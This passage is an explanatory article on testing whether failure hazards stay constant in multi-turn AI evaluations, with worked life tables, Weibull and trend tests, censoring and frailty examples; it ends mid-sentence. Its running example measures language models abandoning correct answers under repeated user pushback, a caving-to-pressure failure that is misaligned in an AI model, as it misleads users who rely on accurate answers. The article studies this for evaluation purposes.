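# Does the Risk of Failure Change Over Time? Testing for Constant Hazard in AI Evaluations

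## What a hazard rate is and what it means for it to be constant

Survival analysis is the branch of statistics that studies how long something lasts before it fails. Nineteenth-century insurers of ships and lives used early versions of it to set their premiums, according to *Assessing Product Reliability*, a handbook from NIST, the US standards agency. Doctors and engineers now use it to study problems ranging from cancer relapse to memory chip failure. Its central quantity is the hazard rate, which is the risk that something fails now, given that it has not failed yet.

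A hazard rate can rise, fall or stay constant over time. *Survival Distributions, Hazard Functions, Cumulative Hazards*, a set of biostatistics course notes, gives an example of each. A car engine's risk of serious trouble in the next month rises as the car ages. Where nutrition is poor, an infant's risk of dying falls over the first year of life. A light bulb's risk of burning out stays about the same however long it has been in use.

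Whether the hazard rises or falls over time also matters when researchers test AI systems, because many tests have multiple steps. A tester may argue with a chatbot over several turns, or an agent (an AI system that takes actions on a computer to complete a task) may work through dozens of steps. Evaluators often reduce the outcome to one failure rate, such as 10% per turn. That number describes the system well only if the hazard is constant, meaning the risk is the same at every turn. If it isn't, systems that behave very differently can get the same score, and predictions about longer runs will be wrong.

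### Failure times, hazards and survival

*Time-to-Inconsistency* (Li, Krishnan and Padman, 2025) studied conversations in which a language model answers a question correctly and the user then pushes back up to eight times. The failure time, T, is the number of the first turn on which the model gives up its correct answer. If the model drops the right answer at turn 5 and returns to it at turn 6, T is still 5. Counting only the first failure matters because NIST reserves the term "hazard rate" for first failures. For a machine that breaks, is repaired and breaks again, engineers use a different quantity, the rate of occurrence of failures.

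Turns are discrete by nature, like the school grade in which a pupil drops out, which is the example in the review *Deep Learning for Survival Analysis* (2023). In discrete time the hazard is an ordinary conditional probability:

h(t) = P(T = t, given that T ≥ t)

The estimated hazard at turn t is the number of conversations that fail at that turn divided by the number that reached it without failing. Suppose 1,000 conversations start, and 100 fail at turn 1, 90 at turn 2 and 81 at turn 3. The hazard is 10% at each turn (100 out of 1,000, 90 out of 900 and 81 out of 810). The number of failures falls only because fewer conversations remain, so a chart of failures per turn can make a constant risk look like a declining one.

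The survival function, S(t), is the probability of getting past turn t without a failure. To get past turn 3, a conversation has to get through turn 1, then turn 2, then turn 3, so the probabilities multiply:

S(t) = (1 − h(1)) × (1 − h(2)) × … × (1 − h(t))

The formula doesn't require the turns to be independent, since each factor is already conditional on surviving the earlier turns. We can also calculate the hazard at each turn from the survival curve, as 1 − S(t)/S(t − 1).

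In continuous time the hazard becomes a rate. It is the probability of failing in a short interval after t, given no failure before t, divided by the interval's length as that length shrinks to zero. NIST compares it to a speedometer reading of 45 mph, which is the speed at that instant and may change a moment later. Unlike a probability, the rate can be greater than 1.

The cumulative hazard, H(t), is the hazard added up from time 0 to time t. Rodríguez, in *Survival Models*, suggests thinking of it as the sum of the risks faced over that period. In continuous time, the probability of surviving to time t is S(t) = exp(−H(t)).

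When time is counted in turns, summing the hazards and taking exp(−sum) overstates the probability of survival. Eight turns at 10% add up to 0.8, and exp(−0.8) is 45%, but the true survival probability is 0.9 to the eighth power, or 43%. The lecture slides *Survival analysis* correct this by summing −ln(1 − h) instead of h, where h is the hazard at each turn. The sum for eight turns is then 0.843, and exp(−0.843) is 43%. The two sums nearly agree when hazards are one or two percent, but they differ more at higher hazards, such as 0.40 against 0.51 for a single turn at 40%.

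If the model gets through all eight turns of a conversation without failing, we know only that its failure time is greater than eight. Statisticians call such an observation right-censored. The conversation still belongs in the denominator of the hazard rate at every turn it reached.

Excluding the conversations that survive can make a constant hazard look like a rising one. Out of 1,000 conversations with a constant hazard of 10% per turn, about 430 get through eight turns and 570 fail. An analyst who keeps only the 570 will calculate a hazard of 18% at turn 1, 53% at turn 7 and 100% at turn 8, because every conversation still left at turn 8 must fail on that turn. Rodríguez points out that the hazard among cases that eventually fail is always higher than the hazard among all cases.

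The standard methods also assume that censoring is noninformative, meaning that when observation stops, we learn only that the failure had not happened by then. Stopping every conversation after turn eight satisfies this assumption. If a tester instead ends conversations early whenever the model starts to waver, the assumption is violated and the estimated hazard will be too low. *Survival Distributions, Hazard Functions, Cumulative Hazards* describes the same problem in medicine, where patients drop out of a study because their disease is getting worse.

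Survivors also provide less information than failures do. According to NIST, a test in which 5 of 10 units fail gives more information than one in which 2 of 1,000 fail, because precision depends on the number of failures. The shape of the hazard is therefore harder to determine for better models, which fail less often.

### Memorylessness

If the hazard h is the same at every turn, the product above simplifies to S(t) = (1 − h)^t, the survival function of the geometric distribution. In continuous time, a constant hazard rate λ gives the exponential distribution, with S(t) = exp(−λt).

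Consider a conversation that has already survived s turns. Its chance of surviving another t turns is S(s + t) divided by S(s), or

(1 − h)^(s + t) / (1 − h)^s = (1 − h)^t

and s has dropped out. With a hazard of 10%, a new conversation has a 43% chance of getting through its first eight turns, and a conversation that has already lasted twenty turns has a 43% chance of getting through the next eight. Having survived carries no information about the risk ahead. This property is memorylessness, and in continuous time the exponential is the only distribution that has it. The course notes put it in terms of light bulbs: a bulb that is five years old is no more likely to burn out next week than one that is a month old.

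A system with a constant hazard therefore has a half-life, as a radioactive isotope does. At 10% per turn, half of all conversations fail within about 6.6 turns, and half of the rest fail within the next 6.6. Ord (2025) points out in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* that the half-life is the median remaining lifetime from any starting point, which is true of no other survival curve.

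"Memoryless" describes the risk of failure, not whether the model can read the earlier conversation. A model that can read the full transcript could still have a constant hazard, though this would be a little odd. One might expect the risk to rise as repeated pressure wears the model down, or to fall as the model settles into an answer it has defended a few times. Ord says that memorylessness would be a surprising property for agents that reason.

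The argument also depends on knowing the hazard. If some conversations are riskier than others and nobody can tell which, then surviving several turns is evidence that a conversation is one of the safer ones. The pooled hazard can therefore fall even when no individual conversation's hazard does.

Rodríguez gives the exponential distribution, which has a constant hazard, a central role in the theory but thinks it is probably too simple to be useful in applications on its own. Ord considers the constant hazard useful even where it fails, as a baseline from which to measure departures. These views are compatible, since a formal test needs something to test against and a constant hazard is the simplest candidate.

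### Three systems with the same total

Three hypothetical systems each complete eight turns without failing 43% of the time. System A fails at the same rate throughout. System B fails often at first and rarely afterwards. System C almost never fails in the first four turns, then fails more and more often.

| System | Hazard at each turn | Survives past turn 3 | Survives past turn 8 | Survives past turn 16, if the last hazard continues |
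|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10% throughout | 73% | 43% | 19% |
| B | 40% at turn 1, then 4.6% | 55% | 43% | 30% |
| C | 1% at turns 1 to 4, then 18.2% | 97% | 43% | 9% |

A benchmark that reports only the share of conversations still correct after eight turns would rank these systems equal. An average failure rate per turn wouldn't distinguish them either, because it is about 0.105 for all three. NIST defines this average over an interval and intends it as a single number that can serve as a specification or target.

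But the best choice depends on how long conversations run. If most users ask a question and push back once or twice, C is by far the best. If conversations run to sixteen turns, B survives more than three times as often as C, assuming the hazards carry on as they were, which eight turns of data can't establish. The remedies differ too. Capping conversations at four turns would leave 4% of C's conversations failing, but 48% of B's. B needs a better reply to the first challenge.

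The systems also differ in what early success implies about later turns. Among conversations that get past turn 4 without a failure, A gets through the remaining four turns 66% of the time, B 83% and C 45%. A new conversation with A has the same 66% chance of getting through its first four turns, as memorylessness requires. The risk of failure falls over time for B and rises for C, so four correct answers are no reason for a user of C to relax.

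### Families of curves

Real hazards rarely change in steps like these, and with limited data it helps to describe the whole curve with one or two parameters. The table lists the families most often used for this. In the first three rows, λ sets the time scale, and doubling it halves every failure time. In the log-normal row, μ sets the time scale, exp(μ) is the median failure time, and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution.

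| Family | Survival function S(t) | Hazard h(t) | Possible shapes of the hazard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential (geometric in discrete time) | exp(−λt); in discrete time (1 − h)^t | λ; in discrete time h | Constant |
| Weibull | exp(−(λt)^k) | kλ(λt)^(k − 1) | Falls if k < 1, constant if k = 1, rises if k > 1 |
| Log-logistic | 1 / (1 + (λt)^β) | βλ(λt)^(β − 1) / (1 + (λt)^β) | Falls throughout if β ≤ 1; rises, then falls if β > 1 |
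| Log-normal | 1 − Φ((ln t − μ)/σ) | density divided by S(t) | Rises, then falls |

The Weibull family is the natural first alternative to a constant hazard because it includes the exponential as a special case, when the shape parameter k is 1. Each doubling of time multiplies the hazard by 2^(k − 1), so the hazard doubles at k = 2 and drops by about 30% at k = 0.5.

NIST gives an example of car fuel pumps whose lifetimes follow a Weibull distribution with k = 1.5 and a characteristic life (1/λ) of 8,000 hours. About 30% of the pumps fail in the first 4,000 hours, compared with 39% under a constant hazard with the same characteristic life. By 8,000 hours, 63% have failed in both cases. By 16,000 hours, only 6% of the pumps are still running, compared with 14% under a constant hazard. Assuming a constant hazard would therefore overestimate how many pumps fail early and underestimate how many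 have failed at any point after 8,000 hours.

The log-logistic hazard can rise and then fall, which the Weibull hazard can't. The lecture slides *Fitting parametric distributions to survival data* show that when the shape parameter β is above 1, the hazard starts at zero, climbs to a maximum and then declines. When β = 2, the peak is at the median failure time. Rocke (2024), in *Parametric Survival Models*, says the log-normal hazard also rises to a peak and then declines towards zero, and remarks that it is often unrealistic for medical and biological data. When σ is large, the peak comes so early that in practice the hazard may look as if it only falls.

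None of these families can produce a hazard that falls and then rises. The Weibull hazard never changes direction, and the log-logistic and log-normal hazards can change only from rising to falling. This limitation matters because engineers often see the fall-then-rise pattern. NIST reports that, over many years and across many kinds of component, the failure rates of mechanical and electronic products have repeatedly followed a "bathtub" curve. The rate starts high and falls as defective units fail, stays flat for a long time, and then climbs as materials wear out.

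If an AI system's hazard had this shape, a Weibull fit would still return a single k. Because the early and late risks pull k in opposite directions, it could land close to 1 and make the hazard look constant. An alternative is to let the hazard take a separate constant value in each of several intervals, as it does for systems B and C. The course notes call this the piecewise exponential and say that with enough intervals it can closely approximate any smooth hazard. However, adding intervals adds parameters, and each one has to be estimated from the failures in its own interval.

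Proportional hazards is a different assumption. It means that a covariate, such as which model is answering, multiplies the hazard by the same factor at every moment, however the hazard changes over time. Two constant hazards are always proportional, but so are two hazards that rise over time while their ratio stays the same. Passing a test for proportionality is therefore not evidence of a constant hazard.

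### Turns, steps and human time

A hazard is a risk per unit of something, and AI evaluations use at least three different units.

When time is measured in conversation turns, the evaluator knows exactly which turn a conversation failed on. But the evaluator also chooses what each turn contains. If the most aggressive challenge comes at turn 6, the hazard may jump there even though nothing about the model has changed with time.

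An agent step is a single action, such as running a command or editing a file, and the agent's behavior affects how many steps a task takes. Suppose two agents each complete a task 80% of the time, one in 20 steps and the other in 60 because it keeps checking its work. If the hazard is constant within each run, it is 1.1% per step for the first agent and 0.4% for the second, though they are equally reliable at the task. Checking can also let an agent recover from a wrong step, so an evaluator has to decide whether failure means the first mistake or the first one the agent doesn't recover from.

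The third unit is the time a task takes a skilled human. Ord uses it to analyse results from METR, a research organisation that tests AI agents on tasks of different lengths. On this scale, survival to 60 minutes means success on a task that takes a skilled human an hour, however long the agent spends on it. Each attempt is recorded only as a pass or a fail, without the time at which the agent went wrong, so the survival curve comes from comparing short tasks with long ones. If the hazard seems to change with time, the reason may be that the short and long tasks are of different kinds.

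A hazard that is constant in one unit needn't be constant in another. Suppose an agent fails at 1% of steps. A task that takes a human half an hour takes the agent 50 steps, but an hour-long task takes it 150 because there is more to keep track of. The agent will complete 61% of the half-hour tasks and 22% of the hour-long ones. If the hazard were constant per minute of human time, it would complete 61% squared, or 37%, of the hour-long tasks. The hazard is therefore constant per step but rises with human time.

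More generally, if the number of steps grows as the k-th power of human time, a constant hazard per step gives a Weibull survival curve with shape k in human time. *Survival Distributions, Hazard Functions, Cumulative Hazards* states the equivalent result that a Weibull failure time raised to the power of its shape parameter is exponentially distributed. A constant hazard per minute of human time therefore implies a constant hazard per step only if tasks that take people twice as long also take the agent twice as many steps.

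## How to test whether the hazard is constant

The null hypothesis in a test of constant hazard is that every turn has the same hazard, whatever its value. The p-value is the probability of getting data at least as uneven as the observed data if the null hypothesis were true. A low p-value is evidence against a constant hazard. Because even a large change can go undetected in a small sample, a high p-value is not evidence that the hazard is constant.

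Analysts may be tempted to skip the test because assuming a constant hazard makes the rest of the analysis easier. The National Academies' *Statistics, Testing, and Defense Acquisition* (1999) notes that statisticians worked out most of the exact methods for life testing under this assumption.

### The life table

Suppose an evaluator runs 200 conversations of up to six turns each. The model fails in 30 of them at turn 1 and in 12, 8, 6, 9 and 19 at turns 2 to 6. The other 116 finish without a failure. The life table shows the hazard at each turn with a 95% confidence interval. The intervals use Wilson's method, which works better than the usual plus-or-minus formula when failures are few.

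| Turn | Conversations that reached it | Failures | Hazard | 95% interval | Failures expected at a constant 8.8% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 200 | 30 | 15.0% | 10.7% to 20.6% | 17.6 |
| 2 | 170 | 12 | 7.1% | 4.1% to 11.9% | 14.9 |
| 3 | 158 | 8 | 5.1% | 2.6% to 9.7% | 13.9 |
| 4 | 150 | 6 | 4.0% | 1.8% to 8.5% | 13.2 |
| 5 | 144 | 9 | 6.3% | 3.3% to 11.5% | 12.6 |
| 6 | 135 | 19 | 14.1% | 9.2% to 20.9% | 11.8 |

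The second column adds up to 957 turns at which a failure could have happened, so the 84 failures give a pooled hazard of 8.8% per turn. Reporting only this figure would hide that the risk is high at the start, low in the middle and high again at the end.

The pooled figure of 8.8% lies outside the intervals for turns 1, 4 and 6. One miss would be weak evidence against a constant hazard, because even if the hazard were constant, there would be about a 26% chance that at least one of six 95% intervals failed to contain it. Three misses are stronger evidence, but counting misses is a crude test. The life table is still useful because it assumes no particular shape for the hazard, so every later test should be read alongside it.

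### Two plots

If the hazard is constant, the cumulative hazard rises by the same amount at each turn, and plotting it against time gives a straight line through the origin. In the example, a constant hazard of 8.8% would add 0.092 per turn. (This uses −ln(1 − h), the version of the sum that matches the survival curve.)

| Turn | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Observed cumulative hazard | 0.16 | 0.24 | 0.29 | 0.33 | 0.39 | 0.54 |
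| Straight line | 0.09 | 0.18 | 0.28 | 0.37 | 0.46 | 0.55 |

The observed curve starts well above the line, drops below it after turn 3 and almost rejoins it at turn 6. Checking only the last point would make a constant hazard appear to fit well.

Bends in this plot show where the risk changes. *Fitting Hazard Models*, a guide to the TemporalHazard statistical software package, plots the cumulative hazard of death for 5,880 patients after coronary bypass surgery. The curve rises steeply in the first months, then runs roughly straight, then bends upwards late in the follow-up. The risk is high at first, then lower, then high again, as in the 200 conversations.

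The log-log plot shows whether a Weibull model fits the data. A Weibull cumulative hazard is (λt)^k, so its logarithm, k ln t + k ln λ, is a straight line with slope k when plotted against ln t. A constant hazard gives a slope of 1. In the example, the slope is about 0.5 from turn 1 to turn 4 and about 1.8 from turn 5 to turn 6. A single line through all six points has a slope of 0.61, which does not describe the data well in either range.

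Plots like these can mislead when there are few failures. In an example from NIST, six of ten units on test fail and the log-log slope is 1.27. NIST concludes that those data alone make it difficult to choose between the Weibull and the exponential. It also warns that the earliest points are the most variable, and that correct models often appear to fit badly by chance.

Another problem is that each point on a cumulative plot includes all the earlier failures. If turn 1 happens to have unusually many failures, every later point is too high as well. The points therefore look smoother than the underlying hazards, and an ordinary regression through them gives the wrong standard error. NIST advises combining plots with formal tests, since readers can spot oddities in a plot that a single statistic can miss.

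### One hazard or six

The most general test compares a statistical model with one hazard for all turns to one with a separate hazard for each turn. The analyst rearranges the data so that each conversation has one row for every turn it reached, with a 1 if the AI model failed at that turn and a 0 if it didn't. The University of Bristol's *Multilevel Discrete-Time Event History Analysis* (2006) shows this layout. The 200 conversations become 957 rows, 84 of them with a 1.

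The next step is a logistic regression, which models the log-odds of failure, ln(h/(1 − h)):

- Constant hazard: ln(h(t)/(1 − h(t))) = α
- Free hazard: ln(h(t)/(1 − h(t))) = α₁ at turn 1, α₂ at turn 2, and so on up to α₆

Singer and Willett (1993) derived the estimators for this kind of model and showed that standard logistic regression software can fit it. Efron showed that as the number of parameters grows, the logistic estimates approach the Kaplan–Meier curve, the usual survival estimate that assumes no particular shape. The null hypothesis of constant hazard is the same model without time. According to Stata's manual entry *Discrete*, users who want a constant hazard don't need a duration variable.

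If the 200 conversations are independent of each other, their 957 rows can be treated as separate observations, because each row contributes one factor to the product of conditional probabilities described earlier.

A model's likelihood is the probability it gives to the observed data. Let L₁ be the highest likelihood the free model can reach and L₀ the highest the constant model can reach. NIST's *Likelihood ratio tests* compares them using the statistic −2 ln(L₀/L₁). If the null hypothesis is true, this statistic approximately follows a chi-square distribution, with degrees of freedom equal to the number of parameters the null hypothesis removes, which here is 6 − 1 = 5.

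In the example, ln L₁ is −273.3 and ln L₀ is −284.6, so the statistic is 22.6 and the p-value is about 0.0004. The older Pearson chi-square test gives nearly the same answer and is easier to do by hand. With d failures observed at a turn, e expected and a pooled hazard of h̄, it adds up

(d − e)² / (e(1 − h̄))

over the six turns. The total is 23.2, with a p-value of about 0.0003. Turn 1 contributes 9.7 of it, turn 6 contributes 4.7 and turn 4 contributes 4.3.

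This test can detect any difference in hazard between turns, but it ignores the order of the turns. It doesn't count a steady rise as extra evidence against a constant hazard, so it can easily miss a gentle trend when the sample is small.

When a model with a separate hazard for each period fits significantly better than a constant hazard, the analyst can look for a simpler model that fits almost as well. UCLA's *Applied Longitudinal Data Analysis* does this with the number of years academics wait for tenure. Giving each of nine years its own hazard yields a likelihood-ratio statistic of 206.4 against a constant hazard. A linear term in time accounts for 170.1 of that, and a squared term adds 31.2. The remaining six parameters add only 5.1, about what chance would produce, so the three-parameter model fits almost as well as the nine-parameter one.

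AI researchers have begun to use models of this kind. *Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents* (Bogdanov, Manakina and Lung, 2026) uses a model with a separate term for each step of a 20-step task.

### The linear trend test

A trend test replaces the six separate terms with a straight line, α + βt, and its null hypothesis is β = 0. The statistic is

z = Σ t(d − e) / √( h̄(1 − h̄) Σ n(t − t̄)² )

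where n is the number of conversations that reached turn t, and t̄ is the average turn number over all 957 rows. Values beyond about ±2 are evidence of a trend.

In the example, the numerator is −15.0 and the denominator is 15.1, so z is about −1.0 and the p-value is about 0.32. The fitted odds of failure fall by about 6% per turn, a drop that could easily arise by chance. An analyst who ran only this test would report no evidence against a constant hazard, even though the test using the free model rejected it with a p-value below 0.001.

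The trend test misses the change in hazard here because the excess failures in the first and last turns cancel out. Turn 1 has 12.4 more failures than expected and turn 6 has 7.2 more, but a straight line can't be above its average at both ends. For the same reason, the test would miss a hazard that starts low, rises, and then falls again. When the hazard rises or falls steadily, the trend test is more sensitive than the six-hazard test because it tests only one parameter.

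Adding a squared term fixes the problem. A curve with a linear and a squared term accounts for 22.7 of the Pearson statistic's 23.2, and the squared term alone has a z of 4.7. But the analyst has to decide to include that term before seeing the life table, because adding terms until one is significant produces false alarms.

### The Weibull test

The exponential is a Weibull distribution with k = 1, so the same likelihood-ratio method can test k = 1 against a free k, with one degree of freedom. In the example, the best-fitting k is about 0.74, the statistic is 6.5 and the p-value is about 0.01.

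The Weibull test rejects a constant hazard, but the fitted curve has the wrong shape. With k = 0.74, the fitted hazard falls throughout, from about 13% at turn 1 to 6.5% at turn 6, but the observed hazard at turn 6 was 14.1%. A user who relied on the Weibull fit would expect the risk to keep falling in long conversations, when it actually rises.

The trend test and the Weibull test disagree because they measure time differently. The Weibull test uses the logarithm of time, so the step from turn 1 to turn 2 (a doubling) is larger than the step from turn 5 to turn 6 (an increase of a fifth). The early drop in the hazard therefore counts for more than the late rise. With more failures at turn 6, the estimate of k would have been closer to 1, and the Weibull test could have missed both the drop and the rise.

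For that reason, a k significantly different from 1 should always lead to a test of the Weibull model against the free one. Here the test statistic is 16.1 on four degrees of freedom, with a p-value of about 0.003, so the Weibull doesn't fit either. The same thing happened on a larger scale with the bypass patients, where a single Weibull curve followed the broad trend in survival but missed the early deaths and the late rise in risk.

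Most Weibull software is designed for exact failure times, but a turn number gives only the interval in which a failure happened. TemporalHazard simulates 400 patients with a constant hazard whom doctors see only every six months. When the analysis treats each death as falling somewhere between two visits, the estimated shape is 1.03, close to the true value of 1. The estimate is 1.46, which looks like a rising hazard, if the analysis instead treats the visit at which the death was discovered as the exact time of death.

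The same mistake is serious in the 200 conversations. Entering the turn numbers as exact times changes the estimate of k from 0.74 to 1.22, so the hazard appears to rise instead of fall. Placing all 30 turn-1 failures at exactly time 1 leaves no failures between time 0 and time 1, so the early risk seems to vanish. The correct calculation uses S(t − 1) − S(t) as the probability of a failure at turn t.

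### Piecewise-constant models

A piecewise-constant model can also test whether the hazard is constant. The null hypothesis is that all blocks of turns share one hazard, and the degrees of freedom are the number of blocks minus one. This test needs fewer parameters than the six-hazard test, which fits one per turn, and unlike the trend test, it doesn't force the hazard onto a line.

The test result depends on where the blocks begin and end. Splitting the six turns into halves gives hazards of 9.5% for turns 1 to 3 and 7.9% for turns 4 to 6, with a p-value of 0.40. Splitting them into three pairs gives hazards of 11.4%, 4.5% and 10.0%, with a p-value of 0.005. Each half mixes a high-risk turn with low-risk ones, which hides the pattern.

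The p-value is valid only if the tester chooses the blocks of turns before seeing the data, for example because they know that the style of challenge changes after turn 3. The split that looks best from the life table is turn 1, turns 2 to 5, and turn 6. It gives a p-value of about 0.00003, but that p-value is not valid because the split was chosen after seeing the table.

The table below compares the results of the formal tests on the same 200 conversations.

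| Test | Null hypothesis | Statistic | p-value | Shapes it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Six hazards against one | All six are equal | 22.6 on 5 degrees of freedom | 0.0004 | A gentle trend in a small sample |
| Linear trend | β = 0 | z = −1.0 | 0.32 | High-low-high and low-high-low |
| Weibull | k = 1 | 6.5 on 1 degree of freedom | 0.01 | Any change of direction |
| Three pairs of turns | All three are equal | 10.5 on 2 degrees of freedom | 0.005 | Changes within a pair |
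| Two halves | Both are equal | 0.7 on 1 degree of freedom | 0.40 | Changes within a half |

It is better to name one main test beforehand, because an analyst who ran all five could report the most convenient of several conclusions. With six or eight turns and a few dozen failures, the six-hazard test is the natural choice, because nobody knows in advance what shape an AI system's hazard will have. With fifty steps, that test would need too many parameters, so a curve or a set of blocks makes more sense.

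### What invalidates the tests

All of these p-values assume 200 independent conversations. Evaluators often have far fewer questions than conversations, because they run each question several times. If one question has a particularly persuasive challenge at turn 6, every run of it may fail there, and the test treats those failures as independent even though they have the same cause.

A rough correction divides the chi-square statistic by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of runs per question and ρ is the correlation between failures at the same turn in runs of the same question. With 40 questions run five times each and ρ = 0.2, the divisor is 1.8. The statistic drops from 23.2 to 12.9, and the p-value rises from 0.0003 to about 0.02. With ten questions run twenty times each and the same ρ, the divisor is 4.8 and the p-value is about 0.4, so the test no longer gives evidence against a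 constant hazard. A more careful method is to resample whole questions, rather than single conversations, and see how much the hazards vary between resamples.

Hazard estimates are imprecise late in a run, when few conversations remain. If only eight conversations reach turn 30 and one fails there, the estimated hazard is 12.5%, with an interval from 2% to 47%. The chi-square approximation also becomes unreliable when the expected number of failures at a turn is below about five. NIST accepts the chi-square test for censored data only if there are enough failures. If a turn has no failures, the logistic estimate for that turn tends towards minus infinity.

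The usual remedy is to merge the late turns into one block. Another is to simulate a few thousand evaluations with a constant hazard of 8.8% and compute the test statistic for each. The fraction of simulated statistics that exceed the observed one is a p-value that doesn't rely on the approximation.

Censoring that depends on risk can also create a false trend. *Survival Analysis and Time-to-Default*, a textbook chapter on credit risk, describes borrowers who refinance elsewhere after their finances improve. Because the safest borrowers leave, the remaining ones are riskier on average, and the estimated hazard of default is biased upwards in later months. A chatbot test could have the same bias if users stop arguing once the model sounds firm.

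The data can't fully show whether this has happened, because nobody observes what would have happened to the censored cases. The chapter recommends assuming that these cases fail at anywhere from half to twice the estimated rate, and checking whether the conclusion holds across that range.

The last threat is a fixed script. If every conversation uses the same six challenges in the same order, no statistical method can separate the effect of reaching turn 6 from the effect of the sixth challenge. The test still shows that the hazard differs between turns, but the reason may be the wording of the prompts.

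Evaluators can avoid this by varying the order of the challenges. With six challenges, six different orders are enough to put each challenge in each position once. The logistic model can then include separate sets of terms for challenge and turn, and evaluators can test for constant hazard by testing only the turn terms.

Even if a test correctly rejects a constant hazard, the result applies only to the pooled hazard. In a mix of easy and hard cases, the pooled hazard can fall over time although the hazard in each case stays constant.

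### How many conversations are needed

To plan a sample, the evaluator has to say which departure from a constant hazard would matter. Each conversation then adds a predictable amount to the expected chi-square statistic:

Σ r(h − h̄)² / (h̄(1 − h̄))

Here r is the share of conversations expected to reach each turn, h is the assumed hazard at that turn, and h̄ is the resulting pooled hazard. The amounts have to add up to about 12.8 for a test with five degrees of freedom, or 7.8 for a test with one, to give an 80% chance of detecting the pattern at the 5% level.

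If the true hazards were the ones in the life table, each conversation would contribute 0.116, so the six-hazard test would need 12.8/0.116, or about 110 conversations. The linear trend test would need about 1,600, and its fitted hazard would fall gently.

When the hazard declines steadily, the Weibull test has the advantage instead. Suppose the hazard follows a Weibull curve with k = 0.8 and, as before, 42% of conversations fail within six turns. Each conversation contributes only 0.019, so the Weibull test would need about 410 conversations and the six-hazard test about 670.

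The required sample grows quickly as the pattern gets weaker. If each hazard were only half as far from the average, the contribution would fall to about a quarter and the required sample would be about four times as large. More reliable models also require larger samples. If every hazard in the life table were a tenth as high, the six-hazard test would need about 1,000 conversations, compared with 110 at the original hazards. Both samples would contain roughly 50 failures, so a reliable model needs more conversations because it fails less often.

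Published simulations also show that tests have limited power in small samples. In *New characterization based exponentiality tests for randomly censored data* (2020), one test applied to 50 cases detected a rising hazard (Weibull shape 1.4) in 74% of simulated datasets, but a falling hazard (shape 0.8) in only 37%. This was easier than testing for constancy alone, because the null hypothesis also specified the hazard rate.

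Simulation is also the best way to plan a complicated evaluation, since it can include repeated questions and uneven stopping. The evaluator chooses a hazard for each turn, generates a few thousand datasets of the planned size and counts how many times the test rejects a constant hazard. *Testing Exponentiality Based on Rényi Entropy With Progressively Type-II Censored Data* (2013) reports the power of its test separately for rising, falling and non-monotone hazards, and evaluators could do the same by repeating the simulation for several shapes.

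### What the Schoenfeld test does

The Schoenfeld residual test, common in survival analyses, tests whether hazards are proportional, though it is easy to mistake for a test of constant hazard. Li and colleagues used it on their eight-turn conversations.

The test is for the Cox model, which *Discrete-Time*, an online textbook chapter, writes as h(t) = h₀(t) · exp(Xβ). The baseline hazard h₀(t) can have any shape, and the covariates X multiply it by a constant factor, exp(Xβ).

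Suppose 60 conversations with model A and 40 with model B are still going, and the Cox model estimates that B's hazard is twice A's. The chance that the next failure is B's is then (40 × 2)/(60 + 40 × 2), or 57%. The residual is 1 − 0.57 = 0.43 if B fails next and −0.57 if A does. If B's hazard is always twice A's, these residuals average about zero throughout. If B fails more often than predicted early on and less often later, the residuals drift downwards, which the test detects.

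The baseline hazard multiplies both models' hazards equally, so it cancels out of that calculation, and the answer is 57% whether the baseline is flat or has just risen tenfold. If A's hazard rises from 2% to 10% per turn and B's from 4% to 20%, the two will pass the Schoenfeld test even though neither hazard is constant.

A failed test is more informative than a passed one, because if the ratio of the two hazards really changes, at least one of them must be changing. But the test doesn't show which one, or in what direction. It also can't be run in an evaluation of a single model with no covariates, because there are no residuals to compute.

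When time is measured in turns, the equivalent check adds an interaction between the covariate and time. UCLA gives an example in which students drop out of mathematics over five terms. Each term has its own baseline hazard in every version of the model. The versions differ only in whether the gap between male and female students stays fixed, varies freely from term to term, or changes along a straight line. Comparing them tests whether the gap is stable. Testing for a constant hazard would mean replacing the five baseline hazards with one.

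## Why a pooled hazard can fall when no individual hazard does

Suppose a model faces equal numbers of fragile and robust questions. At every turn of a conversation, it gives up its correct answer with probability 20% if the question is fragile and 2% if it is robust. Neither hazard changes over time. An evaluator who can't tell which questions are fragile runs 1,000 conversations and computes one pooled hazard for each turn.

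| Turn | Fragile conversations left | Robust conversations left | Fragile share | Pooled hazard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 500 | 500 | 50% | 11.0% |
| 2 | 400 | 490 | 45% | 10.1% |
| 5 | 205 | 461 | 31% | 7.5% |
| 10 | 67 | 417 | 14% | 4.5% |
| 20 | 7 | 341 | 2% | 2.4% |

At turn 1, 100 fragile and 10 robust conversations fail, which gives a pooled hazard of 11.0%. Only 400 of the 890 conversations that reach turn 2 are fragile, so the pooled hazard there is 10.1%. By turn 10 it falls to 4.5%. This decline is a selection effect, because fragile conversations tend to fail first and robust ones make up a growing share of the survivors.

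With about 310 conversations of eight turns each, the linear trend test would have an 80% chance of rejecting a constant hazard. The rejection would be correct because the pooled hazard does fall, but it would be wrong to conclude that the model becomes less likely to abandon its answer the longer it defends it.

An evaluator who made that mistake might put the model through nine practice challenges before each user arrives, correcting it whenever it gave way. Users would still face a hazard of 11.0%, the same as without practice, because practice doesn't make this model firmer. Discarding the conversations that failed during practice would lower the hazard to 4.5%, but only by removing fragile questions.

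*Heterogeneity's Ruses* (Vaupel and Yashin, 1985) describes the same problem among released prisoners, who reoffend at a lower rate the longer they have been out. In its example, 80% of the prisoners have a constant hazard rate of 0.06 and the rest have a constant rate of 0.01. The pooled rate falls from 0.05 at release to about 0.014 after 75 units of time, even though no individual prisoner's rate changes.

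Pooled failure times for the air conditioning systems of a fleet of jet airplanes seemed to show a falling hazard. Proschan (2000), in *Theoretical Explanation of Observed Decreasing Failure Rate*, a reprint of a 1963 paper, analysed each airplane separately and found that each had a constant hazard. The airplanes had different failure rates, which made the pooled hazard appear to fall.

Selection could also explain System B from the first section, which had a hazard of 40% at turn 1 and 4.6% afterwards. Suppose 37% of its conversations always fail at the first challenge and the other 63% have a constant hazard of 4.6%. This mixture would produce the same pooled hazards. In that case, a better reply to the first challenge might only postpone those failures to turn 2.

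### Gamma frailty

Cases rarely fall into two distinct groups. In *The impact of heterogeneity in individual frailty on the dynamics of mortality*, Vaupel, Manton and Stallard (1979) instead gave each member of a population its own frailty, a number that multiplies its hazard at all times, so a case with frailty 2 always has twice the hazard of a case with frailty 1.

If frailty has a mean of 1 and follows a gamma distribution (a flexible family of distributions for positive numbers), and every case has a constant hazard, the pooled hazard rate is

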